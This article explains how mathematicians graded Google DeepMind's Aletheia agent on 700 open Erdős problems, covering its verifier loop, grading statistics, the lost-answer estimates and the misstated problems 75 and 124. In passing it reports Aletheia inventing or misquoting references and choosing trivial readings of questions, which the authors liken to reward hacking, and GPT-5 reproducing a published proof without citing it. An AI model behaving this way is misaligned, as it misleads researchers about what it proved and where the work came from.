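# How mathematicians checked Aletheia's answers to open Erdős problems

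## Erdős's open problems and the AI that was set to solve them

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics system named Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open, and mathematicians then checked the answers that looked promising. They were problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds over his career. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* and included the number of failures, on the advice of Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. They add that people who argue that AI speeds up science tend to show only its successes and leave out the hours spent finding errors in its other answers.

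Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers, in number theory, analysis and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). He lived out of a suitcase for years at a time and stayed with friends. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he scattered problems through papers and letters to colleagues around the world, and often promised cash to whoever solved one first, from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for some he thought hard or important.

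Many of the problems take only a few lines to state. One concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős proved that the sum of 1/(n log n) over the members n of a primitive set is finite, even if the set is infinite. He then asked whether the prime numbers give the largest possible sum. Jared Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved that they do.

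That question is number 164 on erdosproblems.com, a website that the English mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. Bloom had always found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems had been solved and which had been forgotten, so he made a list for his own use and got ChatGPT to write the code for a site. Each problem's entry has a status label, known results with references, and a note on whether anyone has written the statement in a form a computer can check. Since August 2025 readers have also been able to comment. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, the site had 1,179 problems, with 483 (41%) marked as solved. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counts 576 of 1,221 problems as resolved on 17 October 2026.

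Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty. The research group Epoch AI, which tests AI systems, says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that some became central to whole fields, while many others never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort. Tao says their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. A problem can stay open for fifty years because nobody seriously tried to solve it, and Tao warns against reading too much into a problem's age.

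### What "open" means

A problem labelled "open" on Bloom's site may already have been solved. Bloom warns visitors of this in the site's list of frequently asked questions: "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved". In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports from OpenAI, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write that "open" in practice means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one.

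Sawhney knew from experience that this standard is easy to meet. As a graduate student, he worked for some time on problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. He eventually came across the solution in a 1976 paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't specify the problem.

Solutions to Erdős problems are easily overlooked. Solving one of the more obscure problems rarely has consequences for anything else, so the solution is seldom worth a journal article and later papers seldom cite it, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* explains. Some solutions appear in papers about something else. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site, partly because people found or confirmed proofs that were already years old.

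### The claim of October 2025

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney, then at Columbia University, was browsing the site and noticed problem 339, which looked too approachable to still be unsolved. It concerns a set A of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most r members of A. The problem asks whether the integers that are sums of exactly r different members must make up a non-vanishing share of all the integers. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed it alongside many other problems in a 100-page paper. Some 700 later works cite that paper, so a person looking for a solution would have had many to search. Sawhney gave a screenshot of the page to GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's language model, and it returned a reference to a published solution on the first try.

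He and Sellke, who had taken leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, then did the same for every problem labeled "open" on the site. Each time, they gave GPT-5 the problem and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress and to disregard the label. In all, they found published solutions to ten problems, including 339, and noteworthy partial results on about ten more.

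Sellke announced this on X, carefully describing the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice-president in charge of its science work, then repeated the news less carefully, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* records his next sentence, that all of them had "been open for decades". The word "found" caused some of the confusion, since it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up.

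Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that the "open" status "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves ...". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, as Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*. Other OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder. Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* reports. Less than two months later, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the same list.

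The embarrassment drew attention away from how hard some of these solutions had been to find. Problem 515 concerns entire functions, which are differentiable everywhere in the complex plane. Given such a function f that is not a polynomial, is there a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every λ > 0? The answer was in a 1984 paper about integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning roughly that its value at the centre of a circle never exceeds its average around the circle. The function λ log|f| is subharmonic, and substituting it for F turns e^(−F) into 1/|f|^λ. But the 1984 paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. It also settles the problem only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows functions to equal minus infinity at some points, as log|f| does wherever f is zero. Sawhney and Sellke had to read the paper closely, with GPT-5 pointing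 out the relevant passages, before they were satisfied that it does.

Christian Pommerenke had answered Problem 1043 in 1961, in a side remark between two theorems. Even the standard review of the paper missed the remark, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper of his in German.

For problem 750, GPT-5 did slightly more than search. It found a 1982 result about a related question, which guarantees a large piece of a graph that splits into two groups with no links inside either group. It then pointed out that the larger group gives what Erdős had asked for in one part of his problem. This step is easy but was not in the 1982 paper, which shows that looking up an answer can be hard to separate from working one out.

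After October, nobody could assume that a correct proof of an Erdős problem was a new result just because the problem was labelled "open". Someone had to check whether it had already been solved.

### How Aletheia works

Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers. In July 2025 Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. Olympiad problems demand ingenuity, but their solutions use school mathematics and run to a few pages. Research problems draw on a vast literature, and Deep Think made more mistakes and invented more facts when it worked on them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that more computing time would not be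 enough, and they built the agent Aletheia around the model.

The agent has three parts, each of which makes its own series of calls to a Gemini model:

1. A generator writes a draft solution in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. A verifier reads the draft and judges whether the proof holds.
3. A reviser reworks a draft that the verifier has not approved, and the new version goes back for another reading.

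The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. In the second case, Aletheia reports failure.

The developers found that a model catches errors in its own work that it missed while writing, if it is given suitable instructions and sees the finished text without the long chain of reasoning that led to it. They are not sure why. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or the chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look more probable than it should.

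Their tests suggest that the separation helps but has limits. On 30 hard Olympiad-style problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, which human graders marked at 96%. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions and gave up on the rest, and its accuracy on those it answered was a little over 82%. Feng and colleagues count giving up as a strength, because they suspect that many researchers have little time for checking and would accept fewer answers if those answers were more reliable. Nobody knows in advance whether an open problem, unlike an exercise, has a proof within reach. About one in six of the exercise solutions that the verifier passed were wrong, and it may well do worse on open problems.

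Aletheia also searches the web. Without search, the model tended to make up references with plausible authors and journals. Internet access alone did not fix this. Extensive training in using Google Search and a browser removed most of the fictitious papers, but the remaining errors were harder to spot. In one output, Aletheia cited a 1976 paper by Janos Galambos for a "classical result" about prime factors. The paper exists but does not contain the result, so a person who only checks that the references are real will miss such an error.

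For the Erdős problems, the team used a Gemini model from November 2025. It was newer than the Olympiad version but older than the January 2026 version they also tested, so the scores above are a rough guide to what the mathematicians would face. The agent is named after the Greek goddess of truth, a reference to its verifier. The team had far too few experts to read answers to all 700 problems, so they used the verifier to narrow the pile to 212.

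### Validity, intent and novelty

A mathematician checking one of Aletheia's answers must determine whether the proof is valid, whether it answers the question Erdős meant to ask, and whether anyone has already answered that question. An answer can fail any one of these checks and still pass the other two.

Checking a proof's validity is the familiar part of the job and means following the argument line by line. It still requires judgement, because proofs written in prose skip steps, and readers disagree about which steps are safe to skip.

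It can be hard to tell what Erdős meant to ask, because several people have shaped the wording on the site. Erdős sometimes stated a question ambiguously. Bloom has reworded some statements that he found hard to follow, and asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. There are also misprints, including one that Sawhney and Sellke found in problem 1041 during their October search. A small error in the wording can make a hard question trivial, and a system that takes the wording literally will correctly answer the trivial question instead of the intended one.

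Unlike the other two, novelty can never be fully established. One old paper is enough to show that a result is not new, but no amount of searching can prove that no such paper exists. Bloom, Tao and others began after October to post failed searches on the site, recording that searches with GPT-5 and similar models had found no solution to a given problem. Sawhney and Sellke call such a record a "soft certificate".

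Having the AI search the literature doesn't guarantee that it won't borrow from it, either. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes how the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it produced an elegant, correct proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the full result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's, and it had given no source. When asked the question in a new session, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

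Software can do part of the work of checking validity. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a computer can check every step of a Lean proof against a formally stated theorem. If the formal statement is right, a proof that passes is about as certain as a mathematical proof can be, but people still have to judge whether the statement is right. On 30 November 2025, after the startup Harmonic's system Aristotle had proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean, Nguyễn (2025) asked in the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was the correct one. Lean also can't detect that a theorem has already been published. It restricts what a system can use, as Feng and colleagues note, because only a tiny part of the research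 literature exists in Lean, whereas a proof in prose can cite any known theorem. Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than writing it in prose. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, its prose proof took 18 pages, and the Lean version, by Epoch AI's account, took 1.2 million lines.

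## December 2025: from 700 problems to 27 candidates

Aletheia worked through the 700 problems from 2 to 9 December 2025. Its verifier passed 212 candidates to human graders, and Aletheia produced nothing for the other 488 problems. Feng and colleagues describe the same kind of failure on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026 to test AI systems. On four of the ten, Aletheia either printed "No solution found" or ran out of time.

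The sweep used a substantially weaker model than the one Google DeepMind had by January, so the failure rates were already somewhat out of date when the paper appeared at the end of that month.

### The people who checked

Eighteen of the paper's 24 authors have a mark for "mathematical contribution" beside their names. They include Sang-hyun Kim of the Korea Institute for Advanced Study; Junehyuk Jung of Brown University and Google DeepMind; and Tony Feng of the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind. Feng also has a mark for engineering, as do four of his colleagues at Google DeepMind. Thang Luong and Quoc Le, both of Google DeepMind, were the principal investigators.

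Ten of the 18 belong to institutions in South Korea and Taiwan, and only four list Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Quanta Magazine describes one of the 18, Kevin Barreto, as a Cambridge undergraduate.

Feng and colleagues don't say who graded which answers, or which of the 18 counted as specialists. They write that most of the team were not experts in the relevant fields, but a smaller core were. They also thank nine people outside the project for "help, comments, and advice", including Bloom, Tao, and Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and is one of the most active commenters on Bloom's site. They don't distinguish people who judged an answer from people who commented on a draft of the paper.

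The graders belonged to the project whose results they were judging, and some of the mathematicians worked for the company that built the system. This could have tempted them to grade generously, but they marked two-thirds of the answers in the table wrong, which doesn't suggest that they did.

### The quick cut

Feng and colleagues point out that only a handful of people in the world may be able to properly judge a proposed solution to a research problem. Erdős's problems range from prime numbers to infinite graphs, so no small team has a specialist for all of them.

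Mostly non-specialists read the 212 candidates. They worked quickly, even if this made their judgements less reliable, to leave a number that the few specialists could handle. They had essentially finished by 21 December, with 27 candidates left. The specialists then studied these carefully. When they were satisfied that an answer was correct but could not tell whether it was new, they consulted experts outside the team.

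For a hurried reader, discarding a correct answer is a much worse mistake than keeping a wrong one, because the correct answer may be lost for good, while a specialist will probably catch the wrong one after spending some time on it. To avoid losing any correct answers, readers would have to keep every doubtful case. They removed 185 of the 212 candidates, or 87%, and Feng and colleagues don't say how sure a reader had to be before dropping an answer.

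They don't estimate how often the readers were wrong, either. Even careful experts sometimes disagree, as five mathematicians did over Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. Aletheia also answered six First Proof problems, and between two and seven experts judged each answer. They were unanimous on five, and five of seven accepted the sixth. Non-specialists working fast would presumably make more mistakes than these panels did.

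Asher (2026) was surprised that people had to grade the answers and asked in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a thread on a chat forum for Lean users, whether too little mathematics existed in Lean for a computer to translate and check the solutions. Barreto replied that he had pushed hard for automatic translation into Lean, but his colleagues turned the idea down because of the effort needed to check that each formal statement matched its problem.

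Joseph Myers, another participant in the thread, thought an AI that formalised its own work could help separate flawed proofs from valid ones, but would be less help in judging whether they proved anything interesting. That seems right, and it doesn't contradict Barreto's colleagues, who were worried about the formal statements, not the proofs. A Lean filter would also have lost some correct answers, because a system can fail to translate a valid proof that relies on a theorem missing from Lean.

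### The counts

The graders could not reach a verdict on 12 candidates, in some cases because the question was too open-ended. They sorted the other 200 into two classes. An answer was "fundamentally flawed" if its argument failed, and "technically correct" if it proved something under some reading of the problem as stated, even with minor inaccuracies or omissions. Some technically correct answers were also "meaningfully correct", because they settled the question Erdős intended, either with a new argument or by pointing to a published one.

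| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems in the sweep | 700 | |
| Problems with no candidate | 488 | 69.7% of problems |
| Candidates | 212 | 30.3% of problems |
| Ambiguous candidates | 12 | 5.7% of candidates |
| Candidates with a definite grade | 200 | 94.3% of candidates |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% of graded candidates |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% of graded candidates |
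| Technically correct, but for an unintended question | 50 | 25.0% of graded candidates |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% of graded candidates |

Aletheia had a candidate answer for about 30% of the 700 problems. Of the candidates with a definite grade, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% were meaningfully correct. The 13 meaningfully correct answers amount to 1.9% of all 700 problems. If all 12 ambiguous candidates had also been meaningfully correct, the share of meaningfully correct candidates would have risen only to 25 out of 212, or about 12%.

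These rates are much lower than Aletheia's score on PhD-level exercises, where a little over 82% of its answers were right. The verifier could have performed equally well on both, because the share of approved answers that are right also depends on how many correct answers it is given to check. Suppose that a verifier approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of the answers it checks are correct, then out of every 100 it approves 45 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and 82% of the approved answers are right. If only a tenth are correct, it approves 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, and just 33% of the approved answers are right. The second case is close to what happened with the Erdős problems.

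Aletheia's loop of revisions makes this harder to avoid, because it gives a wrong answer several chances to get past the verifier. Feng and colleagues don't give the limit on attempts, but if it were ten, a verifier that approved only 2% of wrong drafts would still let one through on almost a fifth of the problems that Aletheia could not solve. (This assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw, which revisions of the same draft are not.)

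### Thirty-six correct answers outside the specialists' pool

The specialists studied 27 candidates, but 63 candidates were technically correct, so there were at least 36 technically correct answers that the specialists did not study. Presumably these answered questions that Erdős had not meant to ask, since the specialists would have wanted to see any that answered the questions he intended.

Someone evidently recognised these 36 answers as valid, but Feng and colleagues don't say who or when. They describe the first cut as a step to eliminate incorrect solutions, which doesn't explain why it also removed so many correct ones. The quick readers may have noted at the time that these answers were correct but didn't address what Erdős asked, or someone may have gone back to the discarded answers later to complete the table.

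It matters which, because most of the grades in the table are in the same position. The specialists' pool held only 27 candidates, so at least 173 of the 200 definite grades belong to answers outside it, including at least 110 of the 137 labelled fundamentally flawed. The specialists gave the 13 meaningfully correct answers their full attention, but the split between the 137 flawed answers and the other 63 may depend largely on the judgments of readers who had been told to hurry.

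Even so, a moderate number of mistakes would barely change the share of answers that were technically correct. If the readers were wrong about one in twenty of the flawed answers, about seven more would be technically correct, raising the share from 31.5% to 35%. The effect on the successes could be larger. About a fifth of the technically correct answers settled Erdős's intended question, so one or two of those seven might also be solutions, which nobody noticed.

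### What the filters may have lost

The verifier could also have rejected correct answers, and in larger numbers. When Aletheia returns no answer to a problem, it may never have written a correct proof, or it may have written one that its verifier rejected. Someone would have to read the rejected drafts to find out which, and Feng and colleagues don't report doing this for the 488 problems.

The published counts don't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. If it approves 90% of correct proofs, Aletheia produced 70 and the verifier rejected 7, leaving the 63 technically correct answers. If it approves only half, Aletheia produced 126 and the verifier rejected 63. Assuming again that about a fifth of the rejected proofs would have settled the intended question, the project lost one or two real solutions in the first case and 13 in the second, as many as the whole sweep found.

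On an ordinary exam, the developers could measure this by marking the rejected answers against a key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper about testing AI systems on open Erdős problems, points out that open problems have no known answers to grade against, so people would have had to read the rejected work. A random sample would have been enough for a rough estimate. If mathematicians had read the rejected work on 100 of the 488 problems and found no correct proof, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than 13 of the 488 had one. But the other 212 problems were already too many for the specialists, and the sample would have added almost half as many again.

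The First Proof results give some idea of what it means when Aletheia returns no answer. Mathematicians had already proved all ten First Proof statements, so the four that Aletheia left unanswered were provable. Two runs of the agent, using different base models, left the same four unanswered. Both runs answered the other six, but Feng and colleagues report that on three of these, most experts accepted only one run's solution. Some of that difference may come from the models rather than from chance. Still, the results suggest that a second run on the Erdős problems might have replaced some of the 137 flawed answers with correct ones, but might have returned no answer again for many of the 488 unanswered problems.

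People soon used other language models to solve some of the problems that Aletheia had missed. Feng and colleagues list six (205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729) that were solved after the team's initial evaluations but before the paper came out. All six were open in early December, so Aletheia had tried them. Barreto had a part in four of these results, and by 4 January he and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, according to Quanta Magazine. Most likely, Aletheia never found a proof of any of the six, but the published record doesn't rule out that its verifier rejected one or that a hurried reader threw one out.

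Feng and colleagues ran one comparison with another system, using only the 13 problems to which Aletheia had given meaningfully correct answers. They gave these problems to Deep Think without the Aletheia agent, using the same base model and about twice as much computing per problem. Deep Think solved eight. Aletheia had settled four of the other five by finding a published solution, which suggests that the agent's training in web search explains much of its advantage. But because Aletheia had already solved every problem in the comparison, Deep Think could at best have matched it. A fairer comparison would have included some of the 488 problems on which Aletheia gave up, where Deep Think could have found something that Aletheia had missed.

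## Wrong proofs and correct answers to unintended questions

Of the 200 answers that mathematicians could grade, 187 failed. The argument was wrong in 137, and the other 50 were valid proofs that answered questions Erdős hadn't asked. Feng and colleagues explain these 50 in some detail but write little about the 137 wrong arguments.

### The 137 flawed answers

The team didn't publish how many of the 137 had a gap in the logic, a miscalculation or an invented theorem. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues describe the mistakes Aletheia tends to make, based on all their work with the agent. When a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer. It also tends to "fabricate or misrepresent results from legitimate references" to claim a solution.

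Their example of a misrepresented reference, the 1976 paper by Janos Galambos, illustrates how much an argument can depend on an invented result. When the divisors of a whole number n are listed in increasing order, some neighbours have no common factor apart from 1. The question was whether, for almost every large n, the number of such pairs is many times the number of different primes that divide n.

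Aletheia cited Galambos for the claim that, for almost every n, each prime factor after the first few is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. The number 1,806 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 43 fits this pattern. Its divisors begin 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 21, 42, 43, and only four neighbouring pairs in the full list share no factor above 1: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 6 and 7, and 42 and 43. Any product of different primes that fits the pattern likewise has one such pair for each prime. If almost every number fitted it, a negative answer to the question would follow almost immediately. But the claim isn't in Galambos's paper, and it is false, because a typical large number has many prime factors and some of the later ones are too close together. Feng and colleagues don't say whether this answer was one of the 137.

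Google DeepMind's researchers reported that search had not stopped Aletheia's misquotations, and that letting the model run Python code made only a marginal difference to its calculation errors, perhaps because it was already fairly good at calculating. Google DeepMind (2026) was more positive in a blog post of 11 February, writing that Aletheia uses Google Search and web browsing, "preventing spurious citations and computational inaccuracies".

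The researchers also softened their verdict. In an earlier version of the Aletheia paper, Feng and colleagues concluded directly from the Erdős figures that the model was "still highly prone to errors compared to humans". By March 2026, after adding the First Proof results from newer models, they wrote that Aletheia was "still more prone to errors than human experts".

### What outsiders can check

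Feng and colleagues rewrote the solutions printed in the Erdős paper. They tidied the prose, corrected minor inaccuracies, and added remarks where the originals had contained errors. They promised to upload the unedited outputs for these solutions, but did not mention releasing the 137 flawed answers.

Google DeepMind also has a public GitHub repository named "superhuman". Feng and colleagues direct readers there for "full transcripts of prompts and model outputs", but they don't specify whether this includes the answers that the graders rejected. An audit of the 137 would require all of them, and the company doesn't commit to publishing them in either paper. This matters because hurried non-specialists judged most of these answers. With the full set, other mathematicians could look for correct proofs that the graders had missed and count how often each kind of error occurred.

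The team's proposal for documenting AI mathematics doesn't cover failed answers either. For results that depend on AI, they suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs "that contain the essential new insights". A failed answer has no such insight, so a project could follow this rule and publish only its successes. Feng and colleagues went further than the rule by reporting how many answers failed, but readers can't regrade those answers from a count.

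### The 50 answers to other questions

Feng and colleagues describe the 50 valid but unintended answers as "mathematically vacuous". Many were trivial, though not all.

The most common source of trouble was a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which meanings it uses, but the team had not given Aletheia these conventions. Feng and colleagues mention two such terms, convolution and completeness, but don't name the problems in which these terms caused trouble.

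The convolution of two functions f and g is a third function, whose value at n is a sum of products f(a)g(b). The sum runs over all pairs with a + b = n in additive convolution, and over all pairs with ab = n in Dirichlet convolution. Switching from one meaning to the other can reverse the answer to a question, such as whether the convolution stays below some fixed limit. Suppose f and g both equal 1 on the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and 0 everywhere else. Additive convolution then counts the ways to write n as a sum of two powers of two, and there are never more than two (for 10, they are 2 + 8 and 8 + 2). Dirichlet convolution counts the ways to write n as a product of two powers of two. There are 11 ways for 1,024, and the number grows without limit for higher powers.

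Completeness has similar variants. In one common usage, a set of whole numbers is complete if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different members of the set. It is strongly complete if it remains complete when any finite number of members are removed. The powers of two are complete because every whole number has a binary expansion, but they aren't strongly complete, since removing 1 leaves only even sums. A proof that a set is complete may therefore not answer a question about strong completeness.

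In other cases the statement itself was faulty, because someone had copied it onto the site incorrectly or left something out, or because Erdős had made the mistake himself. Ralf Stephan, who took part in the discussion that Asher started, had noticed the same thing in attempts to translate Erdős's problems into Lean. Stephan thought that Erdős had relied on hidden assumptions, so in many cases nobody could get an unambiguous statement from his writing alone.

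Bad wording can also leave a problem neglected. Tao noted that the original statement of problem 728 allowed unwanted "trivial" solutions, and thought this was partly why no one had explicitly addressed the problem before an AI did.

The share of valid proofs that were for the wrong question probably overstates how often Aletheia misread problems. Of its 63 valid proofs, 50 (79%) were for the wrong question, but those 50 were only 7% of the 700 problems in the sweep. Most of the questions it read correctly were hard, so it usually failed to produce a valid proof that would be counted. Its misreadings often produced easy questions, which it could answer. The true rate of misreading is probably higher than 7%, since some of the flawed answers may also have misread the question, but there is no reason to think it was close to 79%.

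Feng and colleagues compare Aletheia's bias toward easy readings to "specification gaming" and "reward hacking", machine-learning terms for meeting the letter of a goal while missing its purpose. The revision loop could produce the same pattern even if the model had no such bias. If several drafts about the intended question fail and the next one happens to take a term in an easier sense, the verifier will approve that draft.

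### Problem 75

Feng and colleagues document Problem 75 at length to show what can go wrong even after everyone agrees that a proof is correct. The problem is about infinite graphs. A graph consists of points called vertices, with edges between some of them. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no two vertices joined by an edge have the same colour. An infinite graph may need infinitely many colours, and infinity comes in different sizes. ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, and ℵ₁ is the next size up. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them.

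According to *Problem #75*, a copy of the entry on Bloom's site, the question was whether there is a graph of chromatic number ℵ₁ whose large finite pieces all contain large independent sets, meaning sets of vertices with no edges between them. For every ε > 0, each piece with n vertices must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices, as long as n is large enough. For a million vertices and ε = 0.1, n^(1−ε) is about 250,000. The two requirements are in tension because the graph needs enough edges that ℵ₀ colours are too few to colour it, but few enough that every large finite piece has a large independent set.

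Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. For any function f, however fast it grows, Lambie-Hanson proved that there is a graph of chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every piece that needs k colours has at least f(k − 3) vertices, for every k from 3 upwards. This means that only enormous pieces need many colours. The rest of the proof is short:

1. Choose f(x) = 2^(2^x). If a piece has n vertices and needs k colours, then n is at least 2^(2^(k−3)).
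2. Take logarithms twice. This gives k ≤ log₂ log₂ n + 3.
3. Colour the piece with k colours. Vertices of the same colour have no edges between them, and the most common colour covers at least n/k vertices. The piece therefore has an independent set of at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) vertices.
4. For any ε > 0, n^ε eventually exceeds log₂ log₂ n + 3, so this independent set has more than n^(1−ε) vertices.

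A piece with 65,536 vertices, for example, needs at most seven colours and so has an independent set of at least 9,363. Feng and colleagues point out that the double exponential was unnecessary, since 2^x would have worked just as well, and that AI proofs are often more complicated than necessary. They add that experts already knew of Lambie-Hanson's result.

Erdős had also suggested that a stronger version might be true, in which the independent sets contain a fixed share of the n vertices. Another of Google DeepMind's internal models, when given problem 75, produced a proof of this stronger version using shift graphs. The vertices of a shift graph are pairs (x, y) of elements from an ordered set, with x before y, and each pair (x, y) has an edge to every pair (y, z).

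Coin tosses are enough to find large independent sets in such a graph. Given any n of the pairs, we can toss a coin for each element in them and keep the pairs whose first element came up heads and second came up tails. No two of the kept pairs can have an edge between them, because the element they share would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so the average number kept is n/4, and at least one outcome of the tosses must keep n/4 or more.

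The graph must also need ℵ₁ colours, which requires a very large ordered set. The model chose one with 2^ℵ₁ elements. Suppose ℵ₀ colours were enough for the pairs. If the ordered set has more than 2^ℵ₀ elements, a theorem of Erdős and Richard Rado guarantees an uncountable subset whose pairs all have the same colour. For any three elements x, y, z of that subset, in order, the pairs (x, y) and (y, z) are joined by an edge and have the same colour, which is a contradiction.

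But the usual axioms of set theory don't guarantee that 2^ℵ₁ is larger than 2^ℵ₀. The model's version of this step was invalid, and the mathematicians repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which states that 2^ℵ₀ equals ℵ₁. They also removed a made-up reference to a result of Erdős and András Hajnal, which the proof didn't need.

The mathematicians later found essentially the same argument in the 1982 paper in which Erdős, Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi had posed the problem. They were still using the logs to work out whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it when outside experts helped them see that both proofs answered the wrong question. Erdős had wanted a graph with both ℵ₁ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₁. He stated this correctly in the 1982 paper and in a 1995 paper, but in another 1995 paper, a survey of his favourite problems, he left out the condition on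 the number of vertices. Bloom's site had accurately copied that version.

The condition makes a big difference, as the shift graph illustrates. Any piece of it with ℵ₁ vertices involves at most ℵ₁ elements of the ordered set, few enough to label each one with its own infinite string of 0s and 1s. Now colour each pair (x, y) by the first position at which the strings of x and y differ, together with the digit of x at that position. If (x, y) and (y, z) had the same colour, x and y would have the same digit at a position where they differ, which is impossible. There are only ℵ₀ of these colours. So no piece with ℵ₁ vertices needs ℵ₁ colours, and the model's example is useless for the question that Erdős intended. (The model's own proof used the same colouring, with longer strings.)

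Erdős and his co-authors had essentially proved the stronger statement without the condition in 1982, so he almost certainly did not mean to ask the weaker one without it in 1995. Only a reader who knew the 1982 paper well would notice this.

### Problem 124

Two days before Aletheia began its sweep, another AI, Harmonic's Aristotle, solved Erdős problem 124 with a proof in Lean. Erdős had dropped a condition from this problem. It concerns a list of different bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

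The answer is yes, and easy to prove, if the powers include 1, which appears once for each base because it is every base's zeroth power. In order, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. The condition on the fractions guarantees that each power in the list is at most one more than the sum of all the powers before it. A known result, Brown's criterion, then implies that every whole number is a sum of different entries in the list. The harder version of the problem excludes 1 and possibly other small powers.

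Erdős stated the problem in three papers and, in Tao's words, "omitted a key hypothesis" in two of them. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that nobody had noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, tried Aristotle on the problem. Aristotle found a proof within hours.

In Nguyễn's thread, Kevin Buzzard suspected an issue with the Lean statement, though he said he had not read it carefully. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed the problem on the website, or even something stronger. The omission was in Erdős's papers, so comparing the Lean statement with the website could not have exposed it.

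Feng and colleagues consider the flaw in problem 124 more obvious than the one in problem 75, because the solution to 124 followed trivially from a known result, Brown's criterion. The solution to 75 also took only a few lines once Aletheia had the right theorem. But that theorem dated from 2020, so a question from 1982 could plausibly have stayed open until then. Brown's criterion was much too old and simple to explain why problem 124 had stayed open.

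### Who was at fault

Aletheia deserves little blame for problem 75. The entry on Bloom's site refers to all three of Erdős's papers, so a very careful reader could have found the missing condition by comparing them. But the mathematicians who checked the answer didn't notice the omission at first either, even though they had good reason to be suspicious.

Misread definitions are more Aletheia's fault. A specialist who finds a three-line solution to an old problem will naturally suspect a misreading and try another meaning. Aletheia used easy readings even where they would be, in Feng and colleagues' words, "obviously unintended to a human expert". Still, no reader can be sure which of two accepted meanings a website uses without seeing its conventions. Bloom had published them, and the team could have included them in the prompts. Since definitions caused most of the 50 failures, much of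 the responsibility lies with how the team set up the sweep, and less with the database.

The First Proof problems offer a comparison, because their authors took them from their own research and the team gave Aletheia the statements unchanged. Aletheia gave 12 answers over the two runs. Most of the experts accepted nine, rejected two as flawed or inadequate, and found that one had misinterpreted the question. One misreading in 12 is well below the Erdős sweep's 50 in 200, which suggests that unclear statements and missing definitions caused many of the 50. The comparison is weak because 12 answers are very few, the runs used newer models, and all the First Proof statements were provable, so a correct reading was more likely to lead to a proof.

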